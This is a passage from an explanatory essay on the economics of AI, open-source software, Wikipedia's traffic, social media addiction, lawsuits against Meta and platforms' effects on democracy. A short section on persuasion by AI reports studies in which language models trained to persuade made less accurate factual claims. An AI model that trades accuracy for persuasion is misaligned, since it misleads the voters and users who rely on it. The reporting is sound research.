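The median user wanted only $11.48. If the researchers had multiplied the median by the number of users, as they did for Facebook, the total would have been about $16 billion. The average is the right figure for a total, but at least $60 of the $124.50 average comes from the 12 per cent who refused even $500. Some of them may need AI for their work and would have refused $2,000 as well, in which case the estimate is too low. Others may not have taken a hypothetical offer seriously.

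Nearly half of the sample used AI at work, so the estimate may again include some wages. The researchers also say they did not count effects on other people or possible harms such as addiction and the loss of expertise. The $172 billion is therefore evidence that users value these tools much more than the companies' sales suggest, but it isn't an estimate of AI's net benefit to society.

### Writing software once or 2,000 times

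In 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School valued open-source software by estimating what it would cost to replace. They combined data on the open-source code in companies' products with data on the code that runs companies' websites, according to The Decoder. Paying programmers to rewrite all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own, the cost would be $8.8 trillion.

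The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because one copy of a program can serve any number of users. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it. Rewriting it once would cost $1 million, while having each company write its own would cost $2 billion. Software is a public good in this respect, like the marsh spraying that protected 1,000 households for the price of one treatment.

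The software is worth at least $4.15 billion but far less than $8.8 trillion. The lower figure is roughly what the world would have to spend to replace all the code once and give it away, and companies would gladly pay that much between them. The higher figure assumes that companies would write the same program 2,000 times. In practice, one would write it and sell it to the others, and many would do without. According to the Harvard abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes, firms would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now without open-source software. That would have taken about a seventh of the world's output in 2020, which is not believable. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, called the paper fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts, and pointed out that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, had sponsored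 it.

### Whether the benefits excuse the harms

William Nordhaus, who also worked on the coal estimates, estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. Customers got nearly all the rest, through lower prices and better products. For every dollar that an innovator earned, other people gained about $44. A company will not spend $10 on research that is worth $100 to the world if it can keep only $2. By Pigou's reasoning, such research deserves a subsidy, and a new tax or lawsuit that discourages innovation could do society far more harm than it prevents.

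This argument probably does show that society has too little innovation on average, but it does not show that the harms are small. Nordhaus studied American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001, comparing the savings from rising productivity with the profits that innovators made above a normal return on their investment. Both figures come from standard data on output, costs and profits, which leave out harms such as asthma and seabird deaths. The 98 per cent that went to customers is therefore a share of the gains before subtracting unpriced harm. It is also an average over thousands of innovations, and a particular one may do much more or much less good than the average.

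A technology's large overall benefit also doesn't justify tolerating harm that is cheap to prevent. The coal power station's scrubber was worth fitting because it prevented more harm than it cost, whether innovators had kept 2 per cent or 90 per cent of the value of coal power. A government can both charge companies for their smoke and subsidise their research.

Nordhaus's point is strongest for goods that are given away. A power station that has to pay for its smoke can charge more for electricity, but Wikipedia is free. If courts made the Wikimedia Foundation pay for every loss caused by a mistake in an article, it might have to close even if its articles did far more good than harm. Volunteers who give away software might likewise have to stop if they were liable for every loss caused by a bug.

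### Who pays for what AI companies train on

People who give their work away often struggle to cover the cost of maintaining it. In 2014 programmers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

AI companies have added to the strain on Wikipedia, one of the main sources of text for training their models. Training a model on an article takes nothing away from other readers, but downloading it uses the Wikimedia Foundation's servers. *Mining the commons* reports that bandwidth used to download images and video rose by 50 per cent from January 2024. According to slides from the Foundation, bots account for 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want the same popular pages, which the Foundation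 keeps ready on servers close to them. Bots work through everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from its main data centres.

Human page views on Wikipedia from March to August 2025 were 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the decline "a structural shift".

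It is uncertain how much of the fall in Wikipedia's traffic comes from AI. Google introduced the AI summaries above its search results in English first, so *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares search traffic to each English article with traffic to its German or French version, and finds that English traffic fell relative to the others. The loss was about 5 per cent of visits from search engines, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, though Google disputes the measure. Search engines bring in 70 to 80 per cent of Wikipedia's traffic, so this would be about 4 per cent of all visits. This estimate leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites a fall of 23 per cent in visits between 2022 and 2025, but the writer doubts that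 AI summaries are the main cause and suspects a generational change.

Readers who get the right answer from an AI summary lose nothing and save a click, but the supply of Wikipedia articles could suffer. Wikipedia recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers, and the Wikimedia Foundation warned in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits could mean fewer of both. This is so far a forecast, and the fall in traffic is much better documented than any fall in the quality of articles.

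The effect is already clear at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer faster, but the answer stays private, so the next person with the same problem can't find it and neither can anyone training the next model. In 2024 Stack Overflow's owner agreed to sell Google and OpenAI access to its archive of answers, which programmers had written without pay.

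Wikimedia now also has paid-access deals with some large users, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and it slows down certain bots that copy its pages. *Mining the commons* raises the concern that the deals look like enclosure, in which landowners fenced off common land for private gain. That comparison seems too strong while anyone may still copy the articles for free. The companies are paying for fast and reliable delivery, so the fee makes them bear a cost they cause, much as Pigou's tax would. But the fee covers delivery and does little for the people who write the articles. The national accounts won't show what those people contribute either, because the 2025 accounting rules treat data as an asset but value it mainly by what its owner spent to produce it.

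Paying for the writing is harder, because Wikipedia is a public good for AI companies too. If one company gave the Foundation enough money to recruit and support new editors, its rivals could train on the improved articles without contributing anything. A government could address this by charging all AI companies a levy, but officials would then have to decide which encyclopedias, forums and programs deserved the money.

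## Social media: compulsive use, and what courts have made companies pay

Facebook's users want money to give it up, which suggests that it does them good. But many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like, and Harris counts addiction among the platforms' social costs. He may be wrong to call it an externality, though, because the harm falls on the user rather than a bystander. The standard argument is that users would delete an app that did them more harm than good.

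That argument has two main problems. A user may plan to spend twenty minutes on the app, spend two hours and regret it the next day. Economists call this harm to her later self an internality. Whether a government should act on it is disputable, because that means favouring what she planned over what she did. Alternatively, she may use the app only because her friends do and being the one person without it would be worse. Other people's use then harms her even if she stays off, which is an ordinary externality and can arise among people with perfect self-control.

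The platforms have little financial reason to fix either problem, because they sell advertising and can show more of it when people spend longer on them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, testified in August 2026 that the company put profits before safety. He said that if people step away from the product, "they [Meta] are not going to make any money" (quoted in Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

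### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,743 users how much money each would need to do this, and about 61 per cent named a sum below $102. Of those who did, they paid a random portion $102 to deactivate their accounts and left the others on Facebook for comparison.

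Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. It also changed their political views and knowledge. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook's mobile app about 22 per cent less than the comparison group.

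These results complicate valuing Facebook by the compensation its users demand. The median user wanted about $100 to leave, yet those who left felt slightly better. Users may have misjudged what life without Facebook would be like, or the questions about well-being may have missed things they cared about, such as news of distant relatives. After the experiment, those who had left asked for up to 14 per cent less to leave again. That supports the first explanation, but they still wanted most of the original sum.

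### How much use comes from poor self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much people's social media use harms them later. In 2020 they asked roughly 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They defined addiction as a combination of habit, where using more today makes a person want more tomorrow, and poor self-control, where a person uses more than she would have chosen in advance.

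To test whether social media use was habitual, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It was still 19 minutes a day below the comparison group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that. Without any habit, people would probably have gone straight back to their old use.

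As a test of self-control, a separately chosen group could set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Limits were optional, but 78 per cent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. The average participant would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, though it would be worth nothing to someone with perfect self-control.

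The 22 minutes understates the problem, because overuse on one day strengthens the habit the next. Allcott and his co-authors combined the two results in a model and estimated that poor self-control causes 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That figure is less certain than the 22 minutes, because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The participants may also have been atypical, since they answered an advertisement during the first months of the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate.

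In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reported that poor self-control added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They valued the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is about $80 a year, or $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users.

The $4.62 works out at less than 30 cents for each excess hour. The figure is low because people get some enjoyment from the excess hours, so the loss is only the difference between that and what they would rather have done. A 30-hour excess that ruins someone's exams causes a far larger loss, which a model of average demand would not capture.

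The measured benefits are much larger than the $20.3 billion. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) reports choice experiments with 19,923 American users, who on average valued X at $78 a month and Facebook at $101. Americans valued each of the four platforms studied at between $53 billion and $215 billion a year. The cost of poor self-control therefore seems to offset only part of what users gain. But these figures, like the GDP-B estimate of $102 billion for Facebook, come from asking people how much money they would need to leave while everyone else stays.

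### Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed American college students about leaving a platform alone and about everyone leaving together. The surveys covered TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in the following two months. Users first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while others stayed on. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had also offered every other participating student at their university money to deactivate. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and having all participating students deactivate, including themselves, with various sums attached to each option.

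| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own access, while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Own access, once others have had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform's existence on campus, to users | −$24 | −$6 |
| The same, including students who don't use it | −$43 | −$9 |

A positive figure in the table is the amount students would need to be paid to lose access, and a negative figure is the amount they would pay to have everyone leave.

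If we treat the TikTok averages as one student's answers and set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, we can see how a positive value becomes negative. She would pay $24 for everyone to leave, so being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off it is worth $55 less, or −$79. The usual survey measures the $55 difference and records it as a benefit. She is better off staying than leaving alone, but both options are worse for her than a campus without TikTok.

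The $39 adds the remaining case, in which she stays and the others leave.

| | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | $39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off staying. If every student reasons this way, they all stay and each gets −$24, although each would get zero if they all left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to leave together would be hard to keep, because each student would gain by breaking it. The table simplifies the experiment, since some students would have stayed on TikTok even in a campus-wide deactivation.

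Students who did not use the apps had even stronger views. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2024 draft by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that these students would pay an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. Some may have disapproved of the apps, or of other people staring at their phones. To check this, the researchers asked a third group of students about map apps, and they put a large positive value on the existence of those apps. This rules out a general dislike of phones but not a particular dislike of TikTok. Among users who wanted a platform gone, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok gave.

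The evidence is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid to have everyone leave the platform, or accepted it without compensation, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10. But when asked more simply whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33 per cent of TikTok users. Because the two measures rank the platforms differently, this study is a poor basis for concluding that one is worse than the other.

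The researchers told students that a campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up, and they admit that this came close to deception. No university reached two-thirds, so no deactivation took place. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a deactivation at about 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely were no keener on Instagram, which suggests that disbelief did not produce the result. The form of the questions did not produce it either. The first question did not let students report that they disliked having access, but even if everyone who asked for no payment had valued access at minus $210, the average value would still have been $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

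The sample is a bigger problem. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, nearly three-quarters of them women, with an average age of about 21. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. Students also spend much of their time among people their own age, so being left out probably hurts them more than it would hurt a 50-year-old Facebook user. It may hurt 14-year-olds even more, but the study did not survey them.

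Pressure on non-users is the sort of harm Pigou proposed taxing, but the tax would be harder to set than one on smoke. A new user may make an app more useful to friends who use it while making life worse for those who don't. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) conclude that a tax high enough to end all use would have made the students they studied better off on average, though the many who like the apps would lose. They see a stronger case for rules against features that make staying away unpleasant, such as TikTok's practice of hiding comments from people without an account. Some of them have a commercial interest in the idea, having founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

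Some parents have tried to solve the same problem without government action. Under an American pledge called Wait Until 8th, they promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when the child is about 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a smartphone.

### What is known about teenagers

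None of these experiments included anyone under 18, and most of the lawsuits concern children. The case against the platforms starts with a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention survey of American high-school students, in which the share of girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a main cause of the rise. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety.

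Sceptics reply that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, and that the link between the two is weak. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Some teenagers also benefit, especially those who can find people like themselves online but not at school.

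But comparing heavy and light users can miss a harm that falls on everyone. If Instagram makes a whole class more anxious, including the pupils who don't use it, those pupils will look no better off than the rest. A 2022 study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this problem by comparing whole colleges, which Facebook reached at different dates between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about a fifth as much as people's does when they lose a job. This is probably the best evidence of harm to a group, but it concerns college students and an early version of Facebook without endless video.

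School phone bans also affect whole groups of people of the right age. Allcott and colleagues cite several recent studies in which bans improved pupils' well-being, academic results or both. A 2025 comparison of 30 English schools found no difference in mental well-being between pupils at schools with strict phone rules and those at schools with lenient ones. But pupils at the strict schools spent about as long on their phones over the whole day as pupils at the lenient ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effects of using phones less.

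Social media probably does a little harm to the average teenager and much more to some. The average matters for a tax, which everyone would pay. In a lawsuit, a jury has to decide what happened to one person, and research that finds a small average effect cannot rule out a severe effect on that person.

### Suing over the design

For years such lawsuits had little chance in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A girl who develops an eating disorder after watching users' dieting videos generally cannot sue the platform for carrying them.

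Her lawyers can instead argue that the platform is a badly designed product. An important precedent came from a crash that killed three young men after they drove at over 100 miles an hour. Parents said a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed had encouraged the driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let their case proceed because it concerned what the company had built and didn't depend on anything a user had posted. Lawyers for young users made the same argument about endless scrolling, notifications and weak age checks. States could also sue over what a company told the public about its own product, because Section 230 doesn't protect those statements.

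Design and content are not entirely separate. The harm from endless scrolling depends partly on what users post, since few people would keep scrolling through dull videos. Judges have disagreed about which claims concern design and which concern content. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who later presided over the states' case against Meta, allowed claims about age checks and parental controls but rejected some others, including one about endless feeds, because she found that they concerned publishing.

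A jury weighing the design argument must also decide whether a feature keeps people on an app because they enjoy it or because it weakens their self-control. This is hard to tell because the feature increases the time they spend in both cases. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose to have the feature if they could decide in advance. Few platforms have published experiments that would answer this, although they constantly test new features on their users.

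### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman known in court as K.G.M. Her case was the first to reach trial among thousands over social media addiction. A judge upheld the verdict in June, and it is now under appeal.

A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million in a case about misleading the public and failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. Much of the harm in that case came from adults who used the platforms to reach children, and compulsive use was a smaller part of it. The $375 million was a penalty under consumer protection law, which allows up to $5,000 per violation, so it equals the maximum for 75,000 violations. Such a penalty depends on the number of violations and may have little to do with how much harm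 they caused.

The same arithmetic can produce enormous sums for a company with millions of users. In a federal case in Oakland, California, Meta said in a filing that penalties might reach $1.4 trillion, about seven years of its revenue, though legal experts thought a penalty that large was unlikely or impossible. Twenty-nine states had sued in 2023, accusing Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding the danger and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began in August 2026. In the second week, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories for up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026), so the jury never decided how much harm the company had done.

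Meta also agreed to change its products for children. Associated Press reports that the terms include

- a "hard cap" on daily use, with enforced pauses
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- stronger checks on users' ages and better parental controls
- limits on "like" counts and other features that invite comparison
- controls on bullying and on material about eating disorders and self-harm.

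Allcott's experiment suggests the cap could work if children cannot easily override it. The adults in that study chose their own limits, though, and a teenager who doesn't want one has a reason to lie about her age or open a second account. A cap that applies to everyone eases the fear of missing out, because friends have to log off too. But this cap covers only Facebook and Instagram, so teenagers who reach their limit can move to TikTok, Snapchat or YouTube.

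Critics doubted that the deal was tough enough. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). Child safety experts and former Meta employees had already dismissed the features that the company added after 2021, such as separate accounts for teenagers, as largely cosmetic. Unlike those features, the new terms are part of a legal agreement, so the states can go back to court if Meta ignores them. The terms' effect will depend largely on the age checks, since a child Meta mistakes for an adult gets none of the protection.

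### Whether $17.1 billion matches the harm

Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. This is a fairer comparison for the settlement than Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, which many reports used. The lawsuits concerned American children, but Meta's revenue comes from users of all ages worldwide.

| Compared with | $17.1 billion equals |
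|---|---|
| Meta's revenue in 2025 | 8.5 per cent, or about a month's revenue |
| Instagram's revenue from American minors in 2022 | about 3.5 years |
| A loss of $80 a year for each American aged 13 to 17 | about 10 years |
| The Los Angeles award of $6 million | awards for 2,850 people |

The first two comparisons show how much the settlement hurts Meta, and only the last two concern harm. The $80 is the yearly loss per person from poor self-control in Allcott's study, applied here to about 21 million teenagers. Over ten years the total comes close to the settlement, probably by coincidence. The $80 comes from adults and covers YouTube and web browsers as well as Meta's apps, so it could be too high for Meta. But it leaves out depression, lost sleep among the worst affected and the pressure on teenagers who stay off the apps, and any of these omissions could make it far too low.

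If only one American teenager in 1,000 had suffered as much as K.G.M., compensating all 21,000 at the rate of the Los Angeles award would cost $126 billion. But lawyers try strong cases first, two companies share that award, and nobody knows how many others could prove that an app had caused their illness. The range of possible harm is therefore very wide, and the settlement falls somewhere within it. Meta settled to avoid a penalty that might have been far larger, and the amount does not appear to be based on any estimate of the harm.

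The settlement money goes to the states, and children and their families may see little of it. After American tobacco companies settled with 46 states in 1998, most states spent most of the money on purposes unrelated to smoking. The social media settlement probably won't be counted in GDP, because it is similar to BP's payment for its oil spill, which statisticians treated as a transfer from business to government.

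A payment for past conduct also differs from Pigou's tax because the amount Meta owes won't rise if teenagers spend an extra hour on Instagram next year. The company's reasons to reduce their use are the new design rules and the private lawsuits still to come. If the rules cut teenagers' use by 16 per cent, as the time limits did for adults, and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Instagram would lose roughly $770 million a year, and the settlement would equal about 22 years of that loss.

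## Advertising-funded platforms and democracy: a harm that is hard to measure

Meta's settlement dealt with harm to children who use its apps. Critics say social media also harms people who may never open an app, by leaving voters worse informed and making supporters of losing candidates less willing to accept the result.

Informed voters are a public good. Suppose a city of a million people is choosing a mayor, the better candidate is worth $100 more to each resident, and one vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. If studying the candidates would lead a voter to switch from the worse one to the better one, her own expected gain is a tenth of a cent, while the city's is $1,000. She therefore has almost no selfish reason to study them. Trust in an honest count is also a public good, because everyone benefits when it helps the losing side accept the result peacefully.

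In *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech* (2019), the economist Paul Romer argues that Facebook and Google are eroding a commons, the values and norms on which democracy depends. In Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising*, he adds that platforms keep people online for longer by drawing them into angry arguments. If a rumour about stolen ballots holds a reader for three minutes and a correction holds her for one, the platform sells three times as much advertising with the rumour. Like a factory that doesn't pay for the harm from its smoke, the company doesn't pay for any resulting loss of trust.

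### How the pursuit of engagement could spread falsehoods

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sets out a version of this argument in *Harms of AI* (2021). In this part of the paper, AI mainly means the software that decides what each user sees. He explains the mechanism with a model he built with Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius. In the model, a user receives an article that may be false and can share it, ignore it or check it. She enjoys likes and reshares but is embarrassed if someone shows that she passed on a falsehood. If her contacts have similar politics, they are less likely to check an article that fits their views, so she runs less risk by sharing it unchecked. A platform that wants to maximize sharing will therefore show doubtful articles mostly to people who already agree with them.

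In the model, the harm can arise even if nobody is stupid or malicious and the platform doesn't care about politics. But the model shows only that the harm could happen. Acemoglu wrote in 2021 that there was "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial", and argued for studying them before they became hard to reverse. In his *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate committee, however, he said existing evidence suggested that social media had contributed to political polarisation, though much about its wider effects remained unknown.

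### Paying people to leave before the 2020 election

The largest experiment on the question gives this view little support. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), academics and Meta researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of these users $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the study compares the two groups over the remaining five weeks.

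Leaving either platform had little measurable effect on how people felt about the other party, what they thought of the issues or whether they voted. The researchers could rule out a change in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points either way. They could also rule out all but a tiny change in how legitimate people thought the election was, which is striking given what followed the vote. People who left Facebook did less politically, but mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions.

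People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, or nearly a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They seemed slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. A later experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found a similar loss of news knowledge during the 2022 French presidential election.

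A small effect on each person can still matter for a country. Leaving Facebook for five weeks reduced hostility between the parties by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent range from almost zero to 0.062. Allcott and colleagues do not count this as significant, because they tested many outcomes and some would look significant by chance. But they also cite an estimate that such hostility has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the estimated reduction is real, five weeks away undid about a year and a half of that growth.

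Facebook may also have won votes for Donald Trump. Leaving Facebook lowered his share of the two-party vote in the sample by an estimated 1.16 percentage points, an effect that fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even if the effect is real, it is hard to count as a harm, because voters disagree about whether it was harmful.

### Changing the feed instead

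Other experiments in the same project, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, kept people on the platforms but changed what they saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* tests the echo chamber in Acemoglu's model most directly. Researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes, including belief in false claims, changed detectably. Another experiment replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed, and a third removed reshared posts. Both changed how much political and unreliable content people saw without measurably changing polarisation.

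These results are evidence against the idea that people hate each other because of what an algorithm showed them last month. They don't settle how platforms affect society as a whole, because everyone in the comparison lived in a country full of Facebook users. Somebody who leaves still talks to friends who stayed, watches television channels that report what is popular online, and votes for politicians who write for the feed. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a narrower objection. Meta had made emergency changes to its standard feed around the election that reduced the spread of unreliable news, so the algorithm that researchers tested spread less of it than usual.

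Researchers ran two newer experiments on X without the company's help, and both did find effects. In one, reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. Showing less material that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democratic rules made people about 2 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale after ten days. This change was much more precise than removing like-minded sources, many of which post nothing hateful.

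In a 2026 study by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, nearly 5,000 American users of X spent seven weeks in 2023 with either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on several issues to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. One reason was that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. This may help explain the null results from 2020, when researchers could only take the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. But the experiment didn't change hostility between the parties, and a shift to the right does not in itself damage democracy.

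In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy from many countries. Many of the studies linked digital media to lower trust in institutions, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. Many also found links to greater political participation and knowledge, most clearly in autocracies and new democracies, where the official press is often a worse source of information than Facebook. Most of the studies were correlational. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* adds that political falsehoods make up a tiny part of what circulates and that Americans seldom share them.

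### Persuasion by AI

Chatbots may change people's minds more than feeds do. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier tests. The one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

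Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in the same year. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A company or campaign that rewards a model only for changing minds could therefore increase falsehoods unintentionally, as can the owner of a feed who rewards only attention.

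It's less clear how much this matters outside an experiment. The researchers paid people to hold a political conversation with a chatbot, which most voters are unlikely to seek out themselves. A chatbot can also argue for either side, or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, so it could leave voters better or worse informed.

### When the local newspaper closes

The evidence is firmer for an indirect harm, the loss of local reporting. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to under $10 billion in 2022, as advertisers moved online. Taken alone, the lost revenue would be a transfer under the reasoning about pecuniary externalities, because advertisers gained cheaper and better advertising. But residents also lost a public good. Newspapers had used part of the money to pay reporters to sit through council meetings, and residents benefited from that whether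 or not they bought the paper.

Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in 2020 that after a local newspaper closed, local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their bonds. On a $100 million bond, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year. They argue that lenders trust a government less when no reporter is watching it. They also found higher government wages and larger deficits after closures. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido found that after the *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for office in the suburbs where it had sold best, and incumbents became more likely to win. Their study covers only one newspaper, and its estimates are imprecise.

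Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin linked the losses to online competition in a 2025 study. They used the dates on which Craigslist, a website of mostly free small ads, reached different American cities. Newspapers that had depended on small ads cut more staff and covered politics less, and people in their areas then voted more along party lines. Craigslist has no feed of provocative posts, so making feeds less provocative would not reduce this harm.

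### Why there is no price for the damage

To set a corrective tax on these platforms, economists would need to know how much an extra hour of use changes what voters know and trust, how much that changes the way a country is governed, and what the change in government is worth. The experiments provide rough estimates for part of the first question and none for the other two.

One rough shortcut for estimating the harm is to start from democracy's effect on income. Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raises GDP per head by about 20 per cent over 25 years. They adjusted for the economic slumps that often come before a country becomes democratic, which would otherwise distort the comparison. If losing democracy reversed that gain, income would fall from 120 to 100, or by a sixth. For the United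 States, with a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, the loss would be $5 trillion a year once the full effect had built up.

The next step is to guess how much platforms raise the chance of losing democracy. The last column compares the result with American digital advertising revenue, which was about $259 billion in 2024.

| Guessed increase in the chance | Expected loss a year | Share of digital advertising revenue |
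|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
| 0.1 points | $5 billion | 2% |
| 1 point | $50 billion | 19% |
| 5 points | $250 billion | 97% |

No evidence favours one row over another, and the correct figure could be negative if platforms help people to hold governments to account. The bottom row of this table is 500 times the top one, a much wider gap than for carbon, where the highest published value for a tonne was about 24 times the old official one.

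Even with a better guess, the calculation would have other problems. The 20 per cent is an average for countries that became democracies, many of them poor, and may not apply in reverse to a rich country that has been a democracy for generations. It also leaves out what most people value about democracy, such as the freedom to criticise the president without going to prison. Finally, the table gives the total harm from all platforms, but setting a tax requires the added harm from a small increase in their activity. Economists could ask people what they would pay for trusted elections, as they did for clean beaches, but they would first have to tell respondents how much damage a plan would prevent, which nobody knows.

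### Taxes meant to end a business model

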